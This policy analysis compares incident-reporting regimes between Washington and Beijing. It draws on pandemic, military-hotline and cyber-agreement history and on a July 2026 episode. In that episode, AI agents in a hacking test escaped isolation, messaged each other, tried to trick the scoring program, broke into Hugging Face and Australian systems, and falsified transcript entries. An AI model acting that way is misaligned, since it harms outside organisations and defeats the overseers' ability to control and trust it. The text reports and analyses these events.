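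A legal duty to report falls on the national government, but the people who know the facts may suffer for reporting them. On January 3, the day Beijing replied to WHO, Wuhan police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues about the new disease. Li had died of COVID-19 by the time a national inquiry found the reprimand improper. The city's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, said on television that a local government could release such information only with authorisation. Gubarev had made much the same complaint about the officials around Chernobyl. Engineers at an AI company may not fear the police, but they may worry about losing their jobs or hurting their employer's share price.

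A cautious official can also use early evidence as an excuse to wait. A few pneumonia patients in winter are normal, and so is a fire at a power station. The official will be blamed at once for a false alarm but may turn out to have been right to wait.

Reporting an outbreak honestly can also bring travel warnings and restrictions. In April 2003 WHO advised travellers to postpone trips to Hong Kong and Guangdong. On January 31, 2020, the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China, a day after WHO had advised against such restrictions. Beijing accused Washington of spreading panic. The clearest example is South Africa, which promptly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021. Within days, Britain, the European Union and the United States had restricted travel from southern Africa, and the South African government complained that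 it was being punished for its skill at detecting variants.

The International Health Regulations try to limit the restrictions imposed on countries that report outbreaks. They require governments to justify any restrictions that go beyond WHO's advice, but set no penalty for failing to do so. Such restrictions may sometimes be sensible, and no government will promise to leave its borders open to an unknown disease. AI companies have the same reason to fear a ban if they report a failure. The two governments could at least agree that a report would not by itself be grounds for sanctions, while keeping the right to block an attack.

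### What brought the facts out

Outsiders made concealment harder in each of these cases. Filters in Sweden detected the radioactive cloud from Chernobyl, a message to WHO revealed the outbreak in Guangdong, and volunteers translated the leaked Wuhan notices. European laboratories in a network set up after Chernobyl detected the ruthenium.

WHO's right to ask questions also helped. WHO may act on unofficial reports and ask the country concerned to confirm them, and the country must give at least a first reply within 24 hours. If the country refuses WHO's help, WHO can share what it knows with other governments when the danger is great enough. The nuclear convention is weaker on this point because it requires a government to answer affected countries' questions only after that government has started to provide information, so a government that says nothing has no clear duty to reply.

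WHO asked China about the outbreak on January 1, 2020, and received an answer within about two days. But WHO had no power to send inspectors to Wuhan, and it depended on Chinese officials for the facts about transmission. Other governments learned from the first case in Thailand, rather than from those officials, that infected people were already travelling.

The US–China incident channel has no outside body that could ask a government to confirm an incident, and Washington is unlikely to want one, since it left WHO in January 2026. The country that suffers the damage would therefore need its own evidence, and nothing like the Swedish air filters exists for AI. The nearest equivalents are the logs of the companies and agencies whose networks an AI system has entered. Companies may be slow to hand these over, even to their own government.

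## The US–China military hotlines and the 2015 cyber agreement

The AI incident channel will join several older US–China arrangements for preventing military accidents. Their main weakness is that Beijing has often declined to talk when relations were bad, which was rarely a problem on the lines between Washington and Moscow. In a 2015 agreement, the United States and China also promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking, and security companies gathered some evidence on whether China kept that promise.

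### What the two militaries agreed

The oldest arrangement is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the two defence ministers signed in Beijing in January 1998. It grew out of a dispute about the law of the sea. China says it can restrict foreign military activity in its exclusive economic zone, which extends 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres) from its coast. The United States says foreign ships and aircraft may operate there freely. It kept operating there while it sought the consultations, according to UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. and China have established a bilateral forum to resolve differences*.

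The *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America* and China's Ministry of National Defense is mostly about meetings. It provides for an annual session of two to three days led by an admiral or general, and allows working groups of specialists and, if both sides want them, special meetings. It does not establish a telephone line, set rules for ships or aircraft, or require either side to warn the other. A government that can't take part need only say so in writing.

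In 2008 the US and Chinese defence ministries agreed to set up an encrypted telephone link. Staff normally arrange a time before senior officials speak on it, so either side can prevent a call by refusing to schedule it. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that when Americans tried the hotlines to China, the phones had "rung in an empty room for hours upon hours".

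Two memoranda followed in November 2014. In the first, the governments set up a system for voluntarily notifying each other of major military activities. The second contains rules for encounters at sea, and the governments extended these to encounters in the air a year later. Crews should, for example, keep a safe distance and avoid aiming weapons or fire-control radar at the other side. In 2015, officials also added a procedure for using the telephone link in a crisis. Neither memorandum is legally binding.

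### How the lines performed in a crisis

On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter and a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft collided about 110 kilometres from the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the Americans landed their damaged aircraft at a base on Hainan, where the authorities held the 24 crew members for 11 days. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a Chinese official who would discuss the collision.

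The 1998 agreement was no help in those first hours, but it was more useful afterwards, when officers held a special meeting in Guam to discuss how to avoid another collision. A year after the accident, the U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S., China Conclude Annual Maritime Safety Consultations* (2002) described the latest annual session, in Shanghai, as "professional and cooperative".

Washington has also withheld contact. It suspended military exchanges after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989 (Congressional Research Service, *U.S.-China Military Contacts*). After the 2001 collision the Pentagon was wary of resuming them, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld did not restart the main defence talks until 2002 (Congressional Research Service, 2005). Both governments have suspended talks to punish each other, although Beijing has done so more often in recent years.

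In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Beijing announced eight countermeasures, three of which cancelled military contacts: talks between regional commanders, an annual policy dialogue and the maritime meetings. The ministers' telephone link was not on the list, but American press reports said that Chinese officials did not return calls from the Pentagon's leaders that week. The Americans needed a rule requiring officials to answer. A rule against suspending the link would have made no difference, because Beijing never formally suspended it.

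On February 4, 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. Beijing again declined, and its defence ministry later said the Americans had not created a "proper atmosphere" for a call. Washington considered the balloon a surveillance craft, while Beijing said it was a civilian airship that the wind had blown off course.

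If Beijing's account was true, China had a strong reason to warn the Americans before they found the balloon and to take Austin's call afterwards; if it was false, a call would have been awkward. Either way, the incident resembles an AI accident in which one country finds something from the other on its territory and cannot tell whether anyone sent it on purpose. The telephone link, which was 15 years old by then, did not help.

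Biden and Xi agreed to restore the military contacts at their November 2023 summit in Woodside. The Pentagon had counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the previous two years, more than in the decade before, and it later reported a marked fall. The fall began around the time of the summit, before most of the talks had resumed. The talks may have contributed, but it is more likely that Xi wanted calmer relations, which led to both the talks and the safer flying.

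Since the restoration, meetings of less senior officers have been more reliable than those of defence ministers. In November 2024, days after the Lima summit, China's defence minister declined to meet Austin, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. It was the first such breakdown in a year, according to Robertson's *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (2024). The maritime group, made up of less senior officers, met in Hawaii in November 2025, according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2025), and twice in 2026. At the second 2026 meeting, which ended in Shanghai on November 20, the two sides reviewed how they had carried out the rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026).

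This is an argument for having junior officials handle AI incidents. Beijing can make a public gesture by refusing a minister's call, but it gains little from refusing a technician's because the refusal would not make the news. Low rank is only partial protection, though, since the maritime meetings were among the contacts Beijing cancelled in 2022.

### The memorandum promised in September 2026

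At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to speed up the military work. According to the Chinese list of outcomes in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two armed forces were to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". It would add to the 2014 memoranda, but neither government has published a draft.

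Officials from the two militaries discussed crisis communications in Washington on November 2 and 3. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) says that they discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly. It describes the working group as annual, but Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026) calls this the group's fourth meeting. The group first met in October 2020, so annual meetings would have made this its seventh.

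Disagreements within the US administration were slowing the talks in mid-November, according to the Russian magazine Profile, which cited the South China Morning Post. The two sides reportedly hoped to reach an agreement before the Shenzhen summit on November 19, but by early December neither government appeared to have announced a signing.

### Beijing's objection to hotlines

Chinese officials have long been suspicious of American proposals for crisis lines and "guardrails". They argue that American ships and aircraft cause the danger by operating close to China, and that better communication would encourage more of these operations by making them safer for the Americans. Some Chinese critics compare a hotline to a seat belt that tempts a driver to speed. In June 2023 Li Shangfu, then the defence minister, said the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay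 away from China's waters and airspace.

Beijing is open to some communication. After the maritime group met in May 2026, the Chinese military agreed that contact helps front-line troops avoid miscalculation, CGTN (2026) reported. In the same statement, the military condemned "close-in reconnaissance" and said foreign forces used freedom of navigation as a pretext for undermining China's security. A Chinese military expert quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) said emergency communication could keep unexpected incidents from escalating.

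American officials reply that the operations are lawful and will continue whether or not China answers the hotline. China's own navy has sent ships into the American exclusive economic zone. At the conference where Li spoke, Austin said that dialogue "is not a reward". The Soviet Union also disliked American surveillance near its coasts, but it kept up its naval talks and hotline with the United States.

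The objection has some logic, since people do take more risks when they feel protected. But it holds only if American commanders rely on a line that China often doesn't answer, and few would. American surveillance flights also continued after Beijing broke off contact in 2022, so the loss of contact did not deter them.

The objection also doesn't fit the refusals very well. Beijing stopped talking over a politician's visit to Taiwan, a balloon above the United States and arms sales. But the U.S. Pacific Air Forces' *U.S., China Conclude Bilateral Maritime Talks* (2015) records that the maritime talks went ahead in November 2015. Less than a month earlier, an American destroyer had sailed close to one of China's artificial islands. Bargaining explains the pattern better. Washington usually wants the talks more than Beijing does, so Beijing can show displeasure by refusing them and lose little.

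The seat-belt objection applies less to an AI line, because no government intends to lose control of a model near China. Chinese officials could still complain that a warning line makes American companies more willing to run dangerous tests. The greater risk is that Beijing will treat answering as a favour and stop answering the AI line too after an arms sale to Taiwan.

### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

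On September 25, 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not use hacking to steal trade secrets and other intellectual property for commercial advantage, or "knowingly support" anyone who did. The promise did not cover spying for national security. American officials blamed China for stealing the personal records of about 22 million people from the US government's personnel office, but that theft would not have broken the agreement. A government could also deny that it had "knowingly" supported hackers who worked for themselves.

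The 2015 agreement set out more formal procedures than the AI channel has so far. Each side promised to respond promptly when the other asked for help with a cybercrime investigation. Ministers would review the handling of these requests twice a year, and officials could use a new hotline if problems arose with a request. Neither government has published a record of the hotline's use.

Ministers or their deputies had held three rounds of the dialogue by the end of 2016. An American official told Reuters, in a report carried by NDTV, that China sent senior leaders to the second round even after the US Secretary of Homeland Security pulled out because of a mass shooting in Orlando. In 2017 the Trump administration replaced the dialogue with a similar one, which met once.

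#### FireEye's count of intrusions

The best-known evidence on the agreement's effect comes from FireEye, an American security company that investigated break-ins for its clients. Its *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 groups of hackers that FireEye believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. From early 2013 to mid-2016, these groups broke into networks 262 times, including 182 times at American organisations. The number of intrusions under way fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

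According to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016), the decline suggested that China was keeping its promise. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi reached their agreement. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2015, and suggested that Beijing might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity. It concluded that the agreement was only one of several changes.

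FireEye's numbers cover only the intrusions the company could see, mostly through its customers. They also include ordinary espionage, which the agreement allowed, so they do not directly measure the theft of trade secrets. The blog emptywheel (2016) pointed out that FireEye had not shown where the decline took place, and that the count might rise as companies discovered old break-ins. Late discovery is a serious problem for the last few months of the data, because intrusions at that time typically went unnoticed for about five months, but it can't explain a fall that had begun two years earlier.

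FireEye also had little commercial reason to invent the decline. IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* reported that in 2016 the company cut jobs and lowered its revenue forecast for the year from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, partly because its investigations had become smaller and shorter. The company would hardly have chosen this explanation, even if managers with disappointing sales may welcome an outside cause.

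Several explanations fit part of the record.

| Explanation for the fall | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The 2015 agreement | Intrusions stayed low in the months that followed | The fall began more than a year earlier |
| Xi's military reforms and anti-corruption campaign | Xi was centralising control of hacking and punishing officers who used state resources for private ends | The main reorganisation came at the end of 2015 |
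| Public exposure | In February 2013 Mandiant, a security company that FireEye later bought, traced years of theft to a Chinese army unit | Intrusions were still high 14 months later |
| American legal pressure | In May 2014 prosecutors charged five Chinese officers, just before the fall | The threat of sanctions came only in 2015 |
| Better concealment | Some groups replaced tools that researchers had exposed | FireEye's investigations also shrank, and at least one group seems to have dropped its American targets |

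The indictments match the start of the decline most closely, but one coincidence of dates is weak evidence. Concealment probably became more important later. American officials and researchers came to believe that much of the work had moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were harder to catch. Fewer but more skilled intrusions could do as much damage as many clumsy ones.

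#### The finding that China broke the agreement

Doubts about China's compliance arose almost at once. CrowdStrike, another American security company, reported attempts to hack technology and drug companies beginning the day after the agreement. American prosecutors later charged three employees of a Chinese security firm, alleging that one of them had stolen data on a new navigation product from the American company Trimble in January 2016. The indictment did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering the theft, so the case did not prove a breach of the agreement.

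The US government directly accused China of violating the agreement in late 2018. Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said in November that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement and that its behaviour had worsened over the previous year. In December the Justice Department charged two men with working with the Ministry of State Security in a campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the campaign had violated the 2015 commitment. Beijing called the charges fabricated.

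The US finding that China broke its 2015 promise is probably correct. There is reason for caution because Washington was fighting a trade war with China at the time and cited hacking as one of its grounds for tariffs. However, Britain examined the same campaign and accused China of breaking a similar promise to London. The available evidence suggests that China reduced its most visible hacking for two or three years but never entirely stopped commercial theft.

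### What the threat of sanctions achieved

The threat of sanctions probably led China to make the promise. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing the government to freeze the property of foreign hackers, and in late August the Washington Post reported that officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. Within two weeks Xi had sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's security chief, to Washington to negotiate. Obama then publicly warned that his measures would put "significant strains" on relations. Beijing had previously denied stealing trade secrets. Days before Xi's state visit, it accepted for the first time, at least on paper, the American distinction between commercial and political spying.

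Sanctions did less to reduce intrusions, since the decline was well under way before anyone threatened to impose them. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, named the threat as one of several causes that had "all contributed to a positive result". The threat may have helped keep intrusions down in 2016, when Obama had the sanctions ready but had not used them, because China then had something specific to lose by resuming the theft. After Washington began to impose tariffs in 2018, partly because of hacking, Beijing had less to gain from restraint. However, the campaign in the December indictment had started years before the tariffs, so they can't have been the main cause of China's breach of the agreement.

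A penalty already in force can also prevent talks. The United States sanctioned Li Shangfu in 2018 for buying Russian weapons. After he became defence minister in 2023, Beijing refused to let him meet Austin while the sanctions remained. In 2015, by contrast, Washington could offer to hold back a penalty in exchange for a promise.

American officials have recently raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. Sanctions for theft give a government a reason to steal less, so the threat might persuade Beijing to promise an end to the copying of American models, which resembles the theft of trade secrets. But the threat would discourage accident reports, because a government that expects sanctions after an accident has a reason to hide it.

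## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in as a test of when to warn

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the American model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The United States and China had not yet agreed on their incident channel, and nobody had a duty to warn China. But the two companies and a group of outside investigators have published enough to show how such a duty would have worked, including whether anyone would have known about the break-in in time to give the warning.

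### What the agents did and who noticed

OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards for a test of how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent had to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Some tasks turned out to be impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat.

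OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. They concluded that the agents were more interested in learning how the scoring program worked, so that they could trick it, than in stealing the answers. Some agents recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in anyway. The agents gained nothing, because OpenAI's scoring never included the check they were trying to get past.

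OpenAI restricted the investigation to the agents' behaviour over 18 days and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators did not examine how well OpenAI had detected or handled the attack, so the account of who noticed what comes mostly from the companies.

OpenAI staff had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem on July 5 did not know about the message board. The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems over the weekend of July 11. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself within days, told law enforcement, and announced it on July 16. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company did not know which model was behind the attack.

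OpenAI didn't know either. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), it asked Hugging Face that day whether the attack had affected OpenAI. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, heard that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that its own agents were the attackers. It admitted this publicly on July 21.

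For about a week, Hugging Face knew about the attack but not who was behind it, and the company responsible did not know it was responsible. No rule could have produced an American warning during that week, but the US could still have asked China about the attack. Hugging Face could not rule out that the attackers were using an open-weight model, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. There is no public sign that anyone in the US government suspected Beijing, but an official who did would have needed a way to ask and to get a quick, believable denial.

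Hugging Face used a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, running it on its own computers. American companies' models had refused to process the records because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 instead. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) pointed out that a US restriction on models such as GLM-5.2 would have kept an American company from defending its own networks.

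### Whether a warning would have been due

The test in the 1971 US–Soviet agreement, if adapted to AI, would require a warning about an unexplained act by an AI system that could lead to war. The break-in was unexplained for a week, but no government was going to fight over an attack on a model-sharing platform, so Washington would not have had to warn Beijing.

The International Health Regulations give the opposite result, because two yes answers to their four questions are enough to require a report. The break-in was unusual, since OpenAI called it unprecedented. It could also have spread abroad, since the agents had access to the open internet and used accounts on four other services. Whether it was serious is arguable, because the agents got deep into Hugging Face's systems but obtained only limited private data, and the company found no tampering with its public models. The first two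 answers alone would have made a report due on July 20 or 21.

The American proposal of September 2026 referred to AI incidents "with potential national security implications", in the words of TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). Whether the break-in would have called for a warning depends on whose security counts. A model that can break into several companies' networks without human direction plainly matters to American security. But as far as anyone has reported, this one did not touch a Chinese network, so an American official could just as reasonably have decided that Beijing did not need to know.

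The differences narrow if the same agents had entered a Chinese ministry's computers.

| Trigger | Hugging Face, July 2026 | The same agents in a Chinese ministry |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 test: unexplained, and could lead to war | No | Yes for the defence ministry, probably no for agriculture |
| Health regulations: two yes answers out of four | Yes | Yes |
| American phrase: potential national security implications | Yes for American security, no for Chinese | Yes |

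The health test covers the most events, and for AI it would probably cover too many. California says OpenAI has acknowledged 80 incidents involving loss of control of its models, according to Talk Fuse's *California sues OpenAI over alleged safety failures and seeks reforms* (2026). Few of those can have been worth a message to a foreign government. The word "unusual" could also exclude serious incidents once break-ins become common. After agents have broken into ten companies, even if the eleventh break-in is the worst, an official could honestly say that it is not unusual.

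A trigger that covered only runaway agents would miss cases in which people act on an AI's mistake. TechSpot, citing unnamed sources, reported that in the spring of 2026 American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report written with the help of AI falsely suggested that it was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials checked the report and found the mistake. The error came from a chatbot, and no AI system had escaped human control. If the account is right, this incident came much closer to a clash between the two countries than the Hugging Face break-in did.

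An AI error that sets off military movements the other side might notice should therefore call for a prompt warning, as should an intrusion into the other country's computers. Officials could establish whether either had happened without estimating the chance of war. The July break-in involved neither, so it belonged on the agenda of the next regular meeting.

### What a useful message would have contained

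Suppose the agents had entered a Chinese ministry's network, and OpenAI had told Washington on July 20. The first message to Beijing might have read:

> A company in the United States found today that AI agents in one of its tests have been entering outside computers without permission since about July 9. The attached list shows addresses on your networks that they reached. No part of the US government ordered this. The company is stopping the tests, but we cannot yet confirm that every agent has stopped. We do not know why the agents did it. We will send an update within 12 hours. Please confirm that you have received this message.

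This leaves out the names of the company and the model, what the test measured, the methods the agents used and any unpatched software flaws. Washington would want to keep most of that from Beijing, and Chinese network staff could begin blocking the agents without it. Finding every way in would be harder, so Washington might have to tell them which software to disconnect.

The message also leaves out the agents' motive, because early explanations are often wrong. In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had broken in to get solutions to the test. The outside investigators later concluded that this was not the main reason. A week after the statement, OpenAI also corrected its description of the more capable model involved. It had called the model "pre-release" but now said it had never intended to release it. Neither mistake did any harm in a company announcement,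 but in a message between rival governments, a wrong statement about motive could look like a lie once the facts came out.

Beijing would find it hardest to believe that Washington had not ordered the intrusion. Technical records might have helped to prove this, but the agents had worked on falsifying them. The investigators found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Greenblatt (2026) explained in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the entries were small experiments and easy to notice. A Chinese analyst who found one in a file from Washington might still assume that a person had put it there.

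Independent investigators would be more convincing than a government, but they need time. METR's team arrived at OpenAI on July 29 and published its report on August 26, five weeks after the first public admission. A government deciding whether to retaliate for an intrusion would not wait that long.

### Comparing the harm avoided with the cost

A simple calculation shows when a warning would be worth sending. Let *p* be the chance that Beijing, hearing nothing, would take the intrusion for an attack and retaliate. Let *H* be the cost of that retaliation to the United States, *r* the share of the risk that a message would remove, and *C* the cost of sending the message, including embarrassment and any secrets it gives away. Considering only its own interests, the United States should send the message if

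*p* × *r* × *H* > *C*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that retaliation would cost $10 billion and that a short message would cost $20 million and remove 40% of the risk. If the agents were in a Chinese ministry's network and the chance of retaliation was 5%, the message would avoid an expected loss of $200 million (0.05 × 0.4 × $10 billion), ten times its cost. In the actual case, Beijing had no intrusion to explain. If the chance of retaliation was one in 10,000, the message would avoid an expected loss of only $400,000 and would not be worth sending. The message would break even at a chance of one in 200.

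The calculation also suggests how much to disclose. Suppose Washington sent a full technical file that removed 60% of the risk but cost $500 million because it revealed what the model could do. In the ministry case, the file would avoid a $300 million loss, more than the short message would, but leave the United States $200 million worse off overall, compared with $180 million better off under the short message.

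Different guesses would change these results, and nobody has good data on the chance of retaliation. How much Washington would lose by warning Beijing can also change overnight. After July 21, OpenAI's role was public, so Washington would have lost almost nothing by telling Beijing about it.

A bigger problem is that the whole country gains if a warning keeps a misunderstanding from turning into a conflict, while the company that reports the accident takes most of the blame. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its part in the break-in, and in November California's attorney general sued the company over it, as CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported. The lawsuit may be justified, since it concerns OpenAI's safeguards, which were plainly inadequate, but other companies will have noticed what followed the disclosure. METR's researchers worried about the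 same effect, and said that fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some of their choices in drafting and editing the report.

### How a report reaches each government

In the United States, state laws impose the main AI reporting duties, and officials decided that California's law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in.

California's law, SB 53, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of them require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition. At a hearing on August 10, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

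Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often has to investigate an event before it can tell whether the event meets these conditions, even though a report is supposed to start that investigation. They are right, and the problem would be worse between governments. If OpenAI had spent two weeks deciding whether its agents had been deceptive, the Chinese government could have drawn its own conclusions in the meantime.

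The main rules on each side compare as follows.

| Rule | Deadline | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Covers few incidents without physical harm |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | Takes effect in January 2027, with the same narrow definition |
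| White House Accord, September 2026 | Safety teams and outside auditors by December 31; minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027 | Voluntary, and none of these deadlines is for reporting an incident |
| China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025 | One hour for operators of critical infrastructure, four hours for most others | Written for the operators of damaged networks, not for AI developers |

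Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had accepted the Accord's deadlines. Their new safety teams and auditors may make the companies more likely to notice runaway agents. That would have helped in July, when OpenAI took 11 days to discover that its agents had rebuilt their message board and begun breaking into other companies' systems. But a company that noticed such agents would still decide for itself whether to tell Washington, unless the coming standards require it to.

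A report filed in California may also stop there, because the law allows but does not require the state to share reports with the federal government. The law protects companies' secrets fairly well. The public cannot obtain the reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). The state's annual summary, first due in January 2027, must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or national security, according to the text published by CounselStack. This confidentiality should make companies more willing to report, but it does not help the information reach an official who can contact Beijing.

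Large developers must also send California a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. This duty does cover models that the public can't use, like the one behind most of the July attack. Quarterly summaries help track trends, but they are far too slow to serve as warnings.

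In August, OpenAI asked California for a stricter law that would require companies to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). It had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. The new requirement would close the most obvious gap, but it would also favor OpenAI, which can afford the monitoring more easily than smaller competitors can.

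China's rules set much shorter deadlines. An operator of critical infrastructure has an hour to tell its supervising department and the police, and the department has another half hour to tell the national authorities if the incident is major. Other companies have four hours to tell the provincial internet regulator, which must pass on reports of major incidents within an hour. In principle, the central government could hear about a serious incident within five hours. The rules also allow lighter penalties, or none, for operators that took reasonable precautions and reported properly, which gives managers some reason not to hide incidents.

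But the duty depends on damage, measured for example by how many people's data leaked or how much money was lost. If Hugging Face were a Chinese company, it would probably have to report a serious enough break-in. A Chinese laboratory whose agents had broken in would have a weaker duty, and perhaps none if the damage was abroad. The regulators who receive these reports may not be the people who would contact Washington. And like the Chinese disease-reporting system before COVID-19, a rule with a four-hour deadline works only if local managers and officials obey it.

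#### The notice to Australia

An American AI company has already had to tell a foreign government about a break-in, and it went badly. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI model entered Australian government systems, including a portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI says it discovered the intrusion in mid-August, while reviewing earlier activity after the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on September 10, in an email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day.

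Staff read the email the next day but did not tell Australia's cyber intelligence agency until September 15, and they first asked OpenAI for details on September 22, according to the timeline in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on the Guardian. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its early findings sooner (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026).

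Australia first asked for details 96 days after the break-in. OpenAI took almost two months to notice the intrusion and almost four weeks to investigate before it emailed the Australian government, which took another 12 days to ask for details. A hotline could have shortened only the last two delays. Australia is also a close American ally and had little reason to think that Washington had ordered the intrusion. If the email had gone to a Chinese ministry, officials there might have wondered why an American company had waited four weeks to write.

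Washington could shorten the reporting path by requiring AI companies to report incidents to a single federal office that also staffs the incident channel. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a similar domestic arrangement, in which companies define incidents in advance and promptly notify a government agency, which then helps contain them. Under the federal requirement, a company would send a short notice within 24 hours of learning that its AI system had entered someone else's computers, and a fuller report weeks later. Beijing could add one sentence to its existing rules so that laboratories must report intrusions by their own systems as well as damage to their own networks.

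### Discoveries that weaken encryption

Nearly all of what OpenAI knew about the July break-in could have been shared with Beijing without much harm, but some discoveries are so valuable that even a vague warning about them reveals something. In late 2026, US officials urged organisations to replace current encryption faster because of unpublished discoveries about it, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discoveries but said they were separate from the results on newer encryption that Anthropic had obtained with an internal AI model and published on November 30.

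Outsiders can't tell how serious the unpublished discoveries are. But suppose an American laboratory's model had found a practical way to break encryption that banks and governments in both countries rely on. Beijing would badly want to know, so it could protect its own systems. American intelligence agencies might prefer to keep the discovery secret, because they could read Chinese messages until Beijing changed its encryption. If Washington described the method, Beijing could use it against any American system that had not yet switched to new encryption.

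Two of the three triggers would nevertheless require a warning. Under the health regulations, such a discovery would be serious, unusual and certain to matter across borders. It would also have national security implications under any reading of the phrase. Only the 1971 test would exclude it, because nothing has happened that the other side could misread as an attack. That also makes the chance of mistaken retaliation close to zero, while disclosure could cost billions of dollars, so the calculation comes out against a warning. If Washington agreed to a trigger that covered discoveries, it would probably break its promise the first time an important one came along. An incident channel should therefore be limited to the actions of AI systems and exclude their discoveries.

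Keeping the weakness secret is also risky. Chinese mathematicians or models may find it too, and if both governments know about it and say nothing, banks in both countries remain exposed. The US officials' public advice is a reasonable compromise, because it told everyone, including Beijing, what to do about the weakness without explaining it. The advice still revealed that a weakness exists, which gives researchers a reason to look harder for it. But the officials had to accept that risk, because they could not get thousands of American organisations to change their encryption in secret.

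The compromise would be harder to maintain if runaway agents used such a method to enter a Chinese network. Washington would have a strong reason to say quickly that it had not ordered the intrusion. It could give the time and the addresses and advise Beijing to change its encryption, but Chinese investigators might work out the method from the traces on their own machines. Washington should probably send the warning anyway, because without it Beijing could still recover the method and would have to guess who had used it.

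## Chip export controls in the bargaining between Washington and Beijing

US export controls limit China's access to the chips used to train and run advanced AI, and to the machines that make those chips. Washington introduced them in October 2022 and has since tightened, loosened and tightened them again. It has traded some of them for Chinese concessions, mainly on rare earths, the metals that go into strong magnets. There is no public evidence that it has traded them for a Chinese commitment on AI safety.

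The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the US export control system for chips. A company that wants to sell a controlled chip to China must apply for a licence, which BIS reviews under a published policy. BIS nearly always refuses if the policy is a "presumption of denial", but may approve the sale if it is "case-by-case review". Washington can therefore open or close the Chinese market by changing that policy, without changing the list of controlled chips. The rules also cover foreign factories that use American technology, including those of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's best chips.

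### How a chip falls under the controls

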